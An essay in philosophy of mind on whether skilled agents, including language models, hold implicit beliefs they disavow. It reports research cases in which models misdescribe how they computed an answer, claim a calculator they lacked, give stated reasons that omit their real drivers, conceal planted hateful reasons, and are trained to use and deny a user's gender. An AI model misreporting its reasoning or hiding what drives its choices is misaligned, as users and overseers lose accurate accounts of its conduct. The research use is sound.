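# Whether language models have implicit beliefs behind skilled behaviour they disavow

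## The problem: skilled agents who misdescribe what they do

People who are good at something are often wrong about how they do it. Baseball batters generally say they watch the ball all the way onto the bat, as coaches tell them to, but their eyes tend to leave the ball before it arrives and jump ahead to where it is about to be. Some philosophers think such a batter has an implicit belief, one that guides his behaviour although he does not or cannot report it. Others think the jump involves only a skill, with no belief behind it. The same disagreement now arises over language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can do a task well and then give a false account of how they did it.

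The jump is well documented. In *Eye and Head Movements of Elite Baseball Players in Real Batting*, Kishita, Ueda and Kashino (2020) tracked the eyes of six Japanese professionals as they batted against former professional pitchers. The batters first followed the ball, mostly by turning the head, and then in almost every trial their gaze jumped ahead of it, starting between 80 and 220 milliseconds before contact. On fastballs the jump came earlier when the batter did not know which pitch to expect, so it isn't a fixed reflex. It also came later in the three players from top-league teams than in the three from farm teams. The timing may therefore be part of what separates a very good hitter from a good one, though six players are too few to settle that.

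"I watch the ball" is not false of every hitter in every sport. Earlier baseball studies, one with batters who did not swing and one with a pitching machine, found that batters tracked the ball mostly with their heads. *The Head Tracks and Gaze Predicts* (Mann, Spratford and Abernethy, 2013) reports that the usual claims, that a batter cannot track the ball and does not watch it at the moment of contact, were not true of two of the world's best cricket batters. Kishita and colleagues also measured only eyes, heads and bats, not what batters believed they were doing. It is plausible that some batters believe they never take their eyes off the ball, but the evidence for this comes from coaching advice and ordinary talk. Fielders are a better example of a measured mismatch between skill and report.

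*Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) looks at people catching a ball that comes straight towards them. Whether the catcher should run in, run back or stay put depends on how the angle α between the horizontal and the line of sight to the ball changes. Suppose the ball is thrown from eye height, will come down exactly at the catcher's eye, and meets no air resistance. At time *t* its height above the eye is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) and its remaining horizontal distance is *v*(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the whole flight time, *v* the horizontal speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing the height by the distance gives tan α = *gt*/2*v*. So tan α grows at a constant rate, and α itself rises more and more slowly until the catch, even while the ball is falling. Air resistance changes the numbers but not this pattern. The ball will land short if the angle starts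 to drop, and will go overhead if the angle's rise speeds up. Fielders run at whatever speed keeps the angle rising at a decreasing rate, so they don't need to predict where the ball will land.

Hardly anyone knows they do this. Reed and colleagues first asked eighteen people who rated themselves above average at ball games how they would know which way to move. Only one, a physics graduate student working it out on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he got its use wrong. The rest either credited "experience" or said they went by the top of the ball's arc, staying put if it was halfway to the thrower and running in if it was closer to the thrower. Nobody can catch a ball that way, because fielders set off before the ball reaches its highest point and have no visual cue for when it does.

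Next, Reed and colleagues explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change for five different throws. Average accuracy reached 98% for some throws but fell to 28% for the ball caught at eye level, which produces the pattern that fielders use to guide their movement. The students were equally confident about all five throws, and those who played at university or regional level did no better than the rest. In the last experiment, nine students caught balls while attending to their own gaze and picked the best of seven descriptions right after each throw. For the catch closest to eye level, film showed the angle rising throughout, but only one of the nine picked the right description. Six chose "up and then remaining constant", and two chose a rise with a dramatic drop at the last moment.

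The six were close, since a rise that keeps slowing looks a bit like a rise that stops. Reed and colleagues reply that people can steer by changes of this kind at much steeper angles, so they must be able to detect them. The participants were students of mixed ability, not professional fielders, and they gave somewhat better answers when they picked from a list just after a catch than when they described an imagined one. They may therefore be able to access some of the knowledge with enough help. But these people gave answers when asked about their method, and many were, in the paper's words, "confidently wrong". Their confidence is a problem for one prominent theory of skill.

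### Know-how as knowledge of facts

Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, for example that Turin is in Italy. Someone who can swim or play the piano has know-how. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that the two differ in kind. His best-known argument is a regress. Suppose that people always had to consider some truth about how to act before they could act intelligently. People can also consider a truth intelligently or stupidly, so to do it intelligently they would first have to consider another truth, and so on without end, and they would never act.

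The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* covers several versions of the regress and the answers to each. The most common answer is that people use what they know without considering it first. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes without thinking about the proposition that this opens the door. The review of Jason Stanley's book *Know How* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises this answer as "Knowledge does not require action to be activated", and Stanley bases his reply to Ryle mainly on it.

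Once the regress argument had been answered, Stanley and Timothy Williamson could defend intellectualism, the view Ryle had attacked. In their 2001 paper, they argue that a person knows how to do something when, for some way *w* of doing it, they know that *w* is a way for them to do it. Part of the support for this view is grammatical. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same structure as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and the second sentence plainly reports that Mary knows a fact, the answer to a question. It would be odd if "how" worked differently from "where", "when" and "who".

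An obvious worry is that someone can know that *w* is a way for her to swim and still be unable to swim. If an instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner "that is a way in which you could swim too", the beginner learns something true about a way to swim but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that one must think of *w* under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, as somebody with the dispositions to carry it out would. Many critics find this obscure. For present purposes, it matters only that their view still requires the swimmer to know that *w* is a way for her to swim.

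### Why the batter is a hard case

The philosophers Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson used players like the batter to argue against intellectualism. These players are examples of no-belief cases, in which someone does something skilfully but seems not to believe that the way he does it is a way to do it. The argument runs as follows.

1. The batter knows how to hit a pitched ball.
2. If intellectualism is true, then for some way *w* the batter knows that *w* is a way for him to hit it.
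3. The relevant *w* is the way he in fact hits, and it includes jumping his gaze ahead of the ball.
4. Nobody knows a proposition without believing it.
5. So, if intellectualism is true, the batter believes that *w* is a way for him to hit the ball.
6. But the batter rejects *w*. He says that he hits by watching the ball the whole way.

The last two steps conflict because the intellectualist's proposition is about how the batter himself hits the ball. On any given swing his eyes either stay on the ball or leave it, and he says that they stay. He could consistently think that there are two ways to hit a ball, but that would be a belief about the ways open to batters in general.

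The move from "he rejects *w*" to "he does not believe that *w* is his way" does need defending. Brownstein and Michaelson base it on the premise that when someone sincerely disavows a proposition, that is some evidence that he does not believe it. This evidence falls well short of proof, because people deceive themselves and misjudge their own minds. But we ordinarily treat a sincere denial as evidence, and anyone who thinks it is no evidence here has to explain why.

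A disavowal here is an explicit rejection, so silence is neither an avowal nor a disavowal. This matters because an earlier objection to intellectualism relied heavily on silence. In *Consciousness, Context, and Know How*, Wallis (2008) pointed to sleepwalkers who have driven cars and to people with profound amnesia, such as the patient H.M., who could not form new memories of facts or events after brain surgery. H.M. improved with practice at tracing a star seen in a mirror, and patients like him learn to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at a normal or near-normal rate without being able to say which moves are good. Wallis took such cases to show that people can have know-how without the belief that Stanley and Williamson say it requires.

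These cases need not trouble an intellectualist much. The sleepwalker offers no opinion about how he drives, and the amnesic patient cannot state the solution but doesn't state a rival one either. Their silence doesn't rule out an unconscious belief, and H.M. may have used some ordinary factual knowledge, since he could not start the tracing task until someone told him again what it was. Wallis has stronger evidence, writing that skilled people will often explicitly deny having the beliefs in question. He cites experiments in which people choose one of several identical objects, mostly according to whether they are left- or right-handed, and then say they chose it because it looked newer.

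Like those people, the batter has a mistaken view of his own method. Attributing an unconscious belief to the sleepwalker fills a gap in the explanation of their behaviour. If we attribute one to the batter, we are saying that he believes both that his eyes leave the ball and that they don't. We then have to explain how he can go on for years without noticing the contradiction, and why the true belief guides his eyes while the false one determines what he says.

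### What an intellectualist can reply

One option is to deny that the batter knows how to hit, since being able to do something does not always amount to knowing how to do it. In Katherine Hawley's example, Susie smokes in order to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but he can't stand the way she taps on the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. Susie annoys Joe every time she tries, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows how to annoy him. Susie and the batter are both mistaken about which part of their behaviour produces the result. But the usual diagnosis of Susie's case is that she cannot annoy Joe intentionally, whereas the batter intends to hit the ball and has trained to do it. Nearly everyone in the debate, including Stanley and Williamson, accepts that a person who does something intentionally knows how to do it. An intellectualist who denies that professional hitters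 know how to hit gives up that principle, and would have to deny know-how to a great many other skilled people too.

Another option is to drop step 4 and allow knowledge without belief. In 1966 Colin Radford described Jean, a student who is sure that he knows no English history. Asked for dates, he gets many right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth I, but feels that he is guessing. Radford thought that Jean knew the date but did not believe it. Most epistemologists disagreed. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested the idea on passers-by on a university campus. Each person read one of five short stories and answered one question, either whether the character knew a certain thing or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version. Across the five stories, 77% of those asked about knowledge said that the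 character knew, and 41% of those asked about belief said that the character believed. For a student who panics in an exam and writes down the right date as a guess, the figures were 87% and 37%.

This shows that ordinary speakers do not find knowledge without belief absurd, which is all Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wanted to show. It helps less with the batter than the headline numbers suggest, because in only one of the five stories does the character flatly reject the proposition that respondents had to judge. In that story, a husband vehemently insists, against overwhelming evidence, that his wife would never cheat on him. 67% of respondents said that he *believed* she was cheating, the highest figure for belief in any of the stories. So most respondents attributed the belief to the character who most resembles the batter, in that he denies outright what his behaviour suggests he has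 taken in. Thirty people's responses to a story about a marriage are weak evidence about eye movements, but they point away from knowledge without belief.

Intellectualists would also face a theoretical problem, because they claimed that know-how is knowledge of facts like any other. Berit Brogaard has proposed that some knowledge rests on practical abilities and doesn't have to meet the conditions for ordinary belief. On that view, the batter could have knowledge without belief. But as Brownstein and Michaelson argue, if know-how is a special sort of knowledge that consists in abilities and needs no belief, it is hard to say how the view still differs from Ryle's.

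The remaining reply is that the batter has a hidden belief: he has a false belief about his method, which he reports, and a true one, which he doesn't. The simplest version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a player's false beliefs about how she catches a ball don't imply that she lacks correct ones. Whether she has them depends on what a belief is. If believing something requires being ready to acknowledge it, she doesn't. On a well-known alternative, associated with Robert Stalnaker, to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that proposition, together with one's other beliefs, were true. A player who intentionally catches ball after ball by a certain method meets that condition, whatever she says about it. The belief also doesn't have to be in words she would recognise. Stanley describes a punch-drunk boxer who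 can only say "this is the way I fight against a southpaw" and act it out, and the boxer surely knows something. A batter might similarly believe that *this* is how he hits, and then describe "this" wrongly.

Brownstein and Michaelson consider the hidden belief the intellectualist's best reply, because it allows that the batter knows how to hit and that knowledge requires belief, without accusing him of lying. In another of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's stories, a professor sincerely affirms that student athletes are as capable as anyone else but goes on treating them as slow. Philosophers were already arguing over such cases, and a familiar diagnosis is that she has an implicit belief at odds with the one she avows. Some add that a mind may keep its beliefs in separate stores, each active only in some contexts, so that the conflicting beliefs are never active together. If Brownstein and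 Michaelson are right, the dispute over know-how has become a more general one about what a person believes when their words and behaviour conflict. They doubt, however, that an explanation that works for prejudice also works for skill.

### The same question about a language model

Reed and colleagues think that the rule fielders follow sits in the strengths of connections between neurons, not in a hidden sentence about angles. To show how it could, they describe a small artificial network built by McLeod and Maass. The network took the changing angle of gaze as its input and gave an acceleration, backwards or forwards, as its output. McLeod and Maass kept the variants that got closest to the ball and recombined them. After about fifty rounds, they had a network that reached the landing point at the same moment as the ball. It did this by keeping the angle rising at a decreasing rate, which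 is the strategy humans use. Unlike that network, a language model will answer if someone asks how it does what it does.

A language model is a much larger neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes how probable each possible next token is. It does this in a series of layers, often dozens, each of which computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The model's weights determine how each layer's activations affect the next layer's. There are billions of these weights, and they correspond to the connection strengths in the fielding network.

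Developers train a language model in two stages. They first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights to improve its predictions of the next token. Much of the model's ability comes from this stage, and the text includes a great deal of human writing about how humans do things. Developers then train the model to act as an assistant, using example conversations and scores for better and worse answers, which also shapes what the model says about itself. Neither stage usually includes a check on whether the model's account of its method matches the method it uses.

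A philosopher who wonders what the batter really believes can study what he says, how he behaves and perhaps eye-tracking data. Researchers who have a language model's weights can inspect every number in its computation, although working out what the numbers mean is a separate problem. They can train a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a piece of information, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means adding a chosen direction (a list of numbers) to the activations and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. An attribution graph maps, for a single prompt, which internal features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the model's answer.

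A model can get a sum right and, when a user asks how, describe a method it did not use. Like the batter, it is mistaken about its own method. A model can also reject a proposition about the world on which its behaviour seems to depend, which makes it more like the husband who insists that his marriage is sound. If the model merely failed to mention the method or the proposition, it would be in the position of Wallis's sleepwalker, and little would follow. When it denies using the method or rejects the proposition, the question is whether it has an implicit belief that guides its behaviour or a skill and no belief at all.

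## Cases in which a language model acts well and says otherwise

Most reports of hidden beliefs in language models concern beliefs about the world, such as beliefs about the model's users or graders. Intellectualism requires a belief about method, so even if all of those reports are right, they don't show whether a model that adds well believes anything about how it adds.

Silence also has to be distinguished from denial, partly because models often disclose what they left out when asked. For example, models that don't mention a hint planted in a problem frequently admit to noticing it when asked directly. This gives four kinds of case, depending on whether the case concerns the model's method or the world, and whether the model denies something or leaves it unsaid.

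| | The model denies it | The model leaves it unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| **A proposition about its own method** | It adds in one way and says that it added in another | It favours hotels near the top of a list and gives reasons that never mention the order |
| **A proposition about the world** | It gives advice suited to a woman and says that it does not know the user's gender | It behaves as if someone is testing it and never says so |

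"Method" here includes the reasons for a choice, such as what led a model to recommend one hotel over another. Models seldom volunteer that they did not use a method. Like the batter, they usually say that they used a different one, and here a model that says this "denies" the first method if it couldn't have used both.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The most detailed example of a model describing its own method falsely comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, so its output doesn't show how it got the answer.

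It is hard to read the method off the model's neurons because a single neuron typically has several unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network to imitate Haiku's neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers can usually tell what a feature responds to from the inputs that activate it. For addition, the team ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They then drew an attribution graph for 36 + 59, working back from the answer.

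The graph has two main paths, which run in parallel:

1. On the approximate path, features for the rough size of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This in turn activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings. It works like an entry in a memorised table, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
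3. The paths then combine. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

At no point does the graph show anything being carried from the ones to the tens.

Because the graph describes the substitute network, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. The team tested it by suppressing features in the original model. With the features for "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The size was still about right, but the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing "ends in 9" fit the hypothesis less well, producing 91 where the same logic predicts 92. Still, one path can clearly be disrupted without the other, which would be strange if Haiku were adding column by column.

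Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in one word and then for a brief explanation of how it got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. To check whether being asked in a conversation had led Haiku to actually use this school method, they traced the answer 95 within that conversation. They found the same features active as when Haiku was given the bare sum.

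Haiku's account is partly true. Haiku does use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, much as the batter does follow the ball for the first part of its flight. For the tens, however, the account describes a carry that did not happen and omits a rough estimate that did. Haiku also correctly says that 6 + 9 is 15 and that 36 + 59 is 95. The case is a good match for the batter's because the words and behaviour disagree only about the method. Applying intellectualism here would require saying that Haiku believes that combining a rough total with an exact last digit is a way for it to add, although it says it did something else.

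Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, offers a likely reason for the mismatch. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do the sums "in its head" without such guidance. Nothing in that training would have made its explanations match the method it used.

Lindsey and colleagues report only one exchange, in which nobody asks Haiku whether it also made a rough estimate. It might have said yes. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successes. The interventions make it unlikely that the two paths merely accompany the calculation, but a better test of the denial would describe the true method to the model and ask whether it used it.

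### How widely the model uses the same circuitry

The features for 36 + 59 are also active where there is no sum written with a plus sign, which suggests they are more than a trick for one kind of prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in a table of astronomical measurements, at the point where Haiku had to predict when an observation would end. The observation began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45.

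The feature for "6 plus 9" also appeared in academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. No one has asked for a sum, and 1959 isn't in the text. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Haiku's prediction for the citation's year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature does the addition.

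Haiku can also use a sum without stating it. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 would by default push the model towards saying "9". Other features indicate that a multiplication is still to come, and the model then uses 9 as an intermediate step to 27. Lindsey and colleagues leave for future work the question of how the model detects that a citation or a table calls for addition.

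*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found even more sharing in a different model, using different techniques. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama adds 6 and 8 to make 14, and only later turns 14 into February. It does this even though its activations represent the months in a circle, which would lead one to expect it to find the answer by moving around the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from the question about months into an ordinary addition problem, Llama tended to answer 14. Even when Llama had got the month wrong, the copied activations gave the right sum 63% of the time.

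Feucht and colleagues traced this to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there, which do the adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours alike. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. This makes it harder to dismiss these models' arithmetic as memorised answers. It isn't a second case of a skilled model with a false account, because the study didn't examine what Llama says about how it adds.

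Haiku also gives a false account of some arithmetic that it may not be able to do. On a problem that requires the cosine of 23,423, it claims to have used a calculator, though it had no access to one. Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign of real calculation in the graph, and think that Haiku was guessing. They can't rule out a calculation that their method misses, and a guess might still draw on some knowledge, such as that cosines are often close to 1 or −1. But if they are right, there is no success to explain, and so no reason to look for an implicit belief or a wordless skill behind it.

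### Stated reasons and the reasons behind a choice

Few studies besides the addition study trace a mechanism and compare it with the model's own description. Evidence about choices is much easier to find, because researchers can infer what drives a model's choices from the choices themselves. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) did this with pairs of made-up options. In one version, a model had to choose which of two drugs would better improve patients' outcomes over five years and name the attribute that had mattered most. Each drug was rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither was better on all four. Other versions used public policies and software.

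Freedman and Toni fitted a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to each language model's choices on 400 such problems. If *p* is the probability of choosing option A, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + β₃*d*₃ + β₄*d*₄

where each *d* is how many levels better A is than B on one attribute, and each β is the weight that the language model's choices imply for that attribute. Multiplying the two gives the attribute's contribution. Suppose the weight is 2 for efficacy and 1 for safety, and drug A is one level better on both but worse on adherence. If the regression predicts that the model will choose A, efficacy is the main driver, since it contributes 2 and safety only 1. A model that chooses A and says "safety" has named the wrong attribute.

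They then tested the regressions on 100 new problems, using four families of language models, each with and without extended reasoning. The regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute that the model named was the one that most influenced its choices only 61.0% of the time. Asking the model separately to score how decisive each attribute was gave a similar result, 61.3%. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on the label, the models named it in no more than 0.3% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

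The gap between 80% and 61% is smaller than it looks, because two attributes often contribute almost equally, and then it hardly matters which one the model names. When one attribute clearly dominates, the model usually names the right one. Its answer differed from the regression's in only 11.0% of the quarter of cases where the top attributes were furthest apart, compared with 42.0% of the quarter where they were closest.

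Some of the remaining disagreements seem to be more than noise. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the main driver identified by the regression, and removed one or the other from the description of the options. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. The regression therefore seems to have been a better guide to what the model was responding to than the model's own answer. Freedman and Toni draw the modest conclusion that the models act as if guided by certain priorities and can report them only in part.

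These choices differ from the batter's case because Freedman and Toni deliberately set problems with no correct answer, whereas the batter either hits the ball or doesn't. The language models are consistent, but it is hard to call them skilled. The results show a model misdescribing its reasons, which is relevant to whether its reports can be trusted. They are less relevant to intellectualism, which is a theory of know-how.

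In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a reason for the models' answers so that they did not have to infer one. They used three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and inserted a sentence into that reasoning as if the model had written it. The task might be to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without an inserted sentence, the models included Einstein, or the equivalent obvious choice in other lists, more than 99% of the time. With one, such as an instruction to leave Einstein out because he was human and the model hated humans, DeepSeek-R1 included the obvious choice 26.4% of the time and two Qwen3 models about 8%.

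The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. When the planted reason was hateful, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 5.1% of its answers, the larger Qwen3 model in 17.9% and the smaller one in 1.0%. The models usually gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. When the planted reason was milder, such as that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, the larger Qwen3 model acknowledged it 70.9% of the time. That model can evidently report a planted reason, so its usual failure to report the hateful ones looks more like concealment than an honest mistake.

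Unmentioned influences are even more common. Two audits compared how often models mention each attribute of an option with that attribute's share of the total influence on their choices. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the models' reasons broadly matched their choices, but a hotel's position in the list had 4.1% of the influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. The most misleading reasons overstated an attribute's influence. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in up to 55% of its reasons, though brand had only 2.0% of the influence.

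The omissions are starker in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), which covers 21,143 stated reasons for recommending a physician. The doctor's gender and ethnicity, which the models could infer from the name, accounted for 3.0% and 3.5% of the influence on the recommendation, but each appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons. A doctor with a Hispanic woman's name was 5.65 percentage points more likely to be recommended than one with a white man's name.

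Gender's influence matters a good deal to a patient or a regulator, because the stated reasons would never reveal it, but it matters less to the argument about belief. Someone explaining a recommendation in a sentence will give the main reasons, and would rarely include a factor with 3% of the influence even if they knew about it. The case would be much closer to the batter's if a model denied that gender had played any part. Leaving gender out of a short list of reasons is compatible with an implicit belief, with a belief the model would readily report, and with no belief at all.

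### Facts that a model uses and says it does not know

When the apparent belief is about the world, examples of models failing to mention it are easier to find than examples of models denying it. Models have exploited a cue about how their answers would be scored without mentioning the cue, and have shown internal signs of suspecting that they were being tested without saying so. The clearest examples of denial are models that researchers trained to behave that way.

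Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built several such cases. In one, they trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 500 questions that users asked about themselves. The answers always suited a user of one gender, though the user never stated it. When asked about daily iron intake, for example, the "female" version learned to recommend 18 milligrams, the usual figure for women aged 19 to 50, and the "male" version 8. Another 150 examples taught the model to deflect direct questions about the user's gender. The researchers also mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation so that the training would not leave unnaturally obvious traces in the activations.

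To test whether the model had learned the user's gender, researchers gave it 400 new questions with two possible answers, one right for women and one right for men. The untrained model did about as well as chance. The trained model did about as well as an ordinary model told the user's gender in the prompt. But when asked directly, the trained model would reply that it had no information about the user's gender and could not work it out from the conversation.

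Cywiński and colleagues then tried to recover the fact from the model's internals. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into features much like those in the addition study, and gave short descriptions of the most distinctive active features to a smaller language model, which had to guess the user's gender. Given only a direct question and the reply, the smaller model was right 50.5% of the time, about chance. Adding the descriptions raised this to 87.0%. On everyday questions about posture or exercise, the descriptions raised its score from 51.8% to 85.4%. Descriptions taken from the original Gemma, before this training, left it at 50.0%, so the signal comes from the training, not the questions.

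The same approach worked less well on another of their models, which had a secret word such as "gold" and gave hints about it without ever saying it. While the model was giving hints, words read from its activations helped the guesser find the secret 85.1% of the time, up from 42.1%. When the model was refusing a direct request for the word, no reading of its internals raised the guesser's success rate above about 4%. This is probably because a model can refuse without representing the word, which leaves little in the activations to find. Failing to find a fact in a model's activations during a denial is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

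A third model received an instruction in a simple code and followed it, but would not reveal the instruction. When the guesser was given words read from the model's activations during direct questions, its score for similarity to the real instruction rose from 13 to 52 out of 100. Some of this increase may not come from the secret training, since the original model could already decode such text to some extent.

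Of these models, only the one with the gender secret denies anything. The one with the secret word says that it has a word and won't reveal it, and refusing to reveal it is a kind of silence. The gender model's denial doesn't quite fit the table either, because the model denies knowing the user's gender but never denies that the user is a woman. It is like someone who carries an umbrella and says "I have no idea whether it will rain". She would reject the proposition that her behaviour seems to depend on only if she said "it won't rain".

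It is also unclear how much the model's denial should count as evidence about its beliefs. The model denies knowing the user's gender because researchers rewarded it for imitating examples of that denial, whereas the batter has no reason to mislead anyone about what his eyes do. The study shows that a model can use a fact while denying that it knows it, and that the fact can still be detectable in the model's internal states. It is not evidence that ordinary training often produces such models.

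In a natural case of outright rejection, a model would represent something about the world, act on it, and say the opposite, without special training. Grammar is one candidate, since a model's stated judgment of a sentence can conflict with the probabilities it assigns. Moral judgment is another plausible candidate, since training to be agreeable might teach a model not to state uncharitable judgments it has formed.

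*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) examines how language models rate the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. Their ratings are kinder than people's, and in particular are lower for self-interest and the wish to harm the colleague. The models may represent the malice internally but leave it out of their ratings. To test this, Wu and Shi trained probes to read four motives from the activations of Gemma 4 12B, and compared each reading with the rating the model was about to give. They put both on a scale where 0 matches texts that state an opposing motive and 1 matches texts that state the motive outright.

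The probes detected no hidden intent to harm. When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the probe for that motive read 0.10 and Gemma's rating was −0.02, a difference well within the margin of error. The probe could detect the motive, because it rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story said that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague, and the ratings rose too. Gemma did, however, affirm good motives more strongly than the probes detected them in its activations. Concern for others scored 0.79 in the ratings and 0.05 on the probe, and duty scored 1.18 in the ratings and 0.69 on the probe.

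The model asserts something that it barely represents, at least along the directions that the probes read, which is nearly the reverse of an implicit belief. This was one scenario and one model, and a probe can miss information stored in some other form. But there are still few cases in which an ordinarily trained model rejects a proposition about the world while demonstrably relying on it, and a preregistered search in a promising place did not find one.

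## The first view: an implicit belief guides the behaviour

If a woman says it won't rain but takes an umbrella, a belief that it will rain explains why she took it. On the first view, skilled agents likewise believe the proposition that best explains what they do, even if they deny it. Proponents must then explain how one person can hold both that belief and the one they report. The most developed answer is that beliefs are fragmented.

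### One map or an atlas

Many philosophical models of belief are unified. They use a single object, such as the set of possible worlds a person has not ruled out, to represent everything the person believes at a given time and to explain everything the person does on purpose. Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer, and on a unified model each person has only one map and always steers by it.

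*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) describes people who don't fit this picture. When asked the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, Lucille hesitates and says she doesn't know. When asked whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". Both questions need the same piece of information. Her first answer is puzzling if her one map contains that information, and her second is puzzling if it doesn't.

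The best-known case comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1982 that he had once believed that the railway in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan describes how such a person might behave. When asked which way is north, he points along the tracks if he is on the train and across the street if he is on Nassau Street. To get from one to the other, he always walks at right angles to them.

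We could try to save the single map by letting it contain a contradiction. But Lewis didn't act like someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible, and it is hard to say how such a person would act. He would act at some times like someone with one ordinary picture of the town, and at other times like someone with a different one. Egan, building on Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, therefore replaces the map with an atlas, from which a person uses different pages for different purposes. In the simplest version, a person's overall state of belief is a set of pairs

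{(*B*₁, *C*₁), (*B*₂, *C*₂), …}

where each *B* is a set of possible worlds and each *C* specifies the behaviour that *B* guides. A person believes *p* in a given fragment if *p* is true in every world in that fragment's *B*. For Lewis, *B*₁ contains only worlds where the tracks and the street both run north–south, and he steers by it on the train. *B*₂ contains only worlds where both run east–west, and he steers by it on Nassau Street. "They are parallel" is true throughout both sets, so that belief is always available to him. Neither set contains a contradiction. As Lewis put it, the body of beliefs "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

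### A chess player who gives bad advice

Lewis's two maps are used at different times, whereas a batter could in principle misdescribe his swing while swinging. Egan adapts an example from Stalnaker to cover such simultaneous cases. Ron plays chess shrewdly and consistently well, and the natural explanation is that he has many true beliefs about strategy. But he is terrible at putting strategy into words, and he plays an expert game while giving his classmates sincere but awful advice about theirs.

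Suppose Ron is especially good at endgames, where he moves his king towards the centre once most of the pieces are gone. A classmate asks whether she should do the same, and he tells her to keep her king in the corner until the end. Let *P* be the proposition that the king belongs near the centre late in the game. Ron denies *P* even though he plays as if it were true.

The belief that *P*, together with his wish to win and what he sees on the board, leads him to make different moves in different positions. It also explains characteristic mistakes, since he may bring his king out in an unusual endgame where it should have stayed put. His belief that *P* is false, together with his wish to help, leads him to give the advice, and he would be surprised if his classmate lost the game by following it. He also isn't misleading her, as he would be if he didn't believe his own advice. Each belief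 does what we expect of a belief within its own domain, so we have no reason to call either of them fake.

Because Ron plays and advises at the same time, each *C* has to specify kinds of behaviour as well as circumstances. Egan, following Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, sees a risk in this flexibility. If a theorist can add a new fragment for every new thing a person does, the theory fits any behaviour and ends up only listing what the person does. Ron's case avoids this because one fragment covers all his play and another all his advice. But Egan regards the general problem as open and urgent. One proposal is to require that fragments match how a mind actually stores information.

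### How people come to believe both things

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) take up that proposal and argue that human memory actually consists of separate stores. On their account, a contradiction within one store triggers an attempt to resolve it, but a contradiction between two stores need not. New information normally changes only the store that is active when it arrives.

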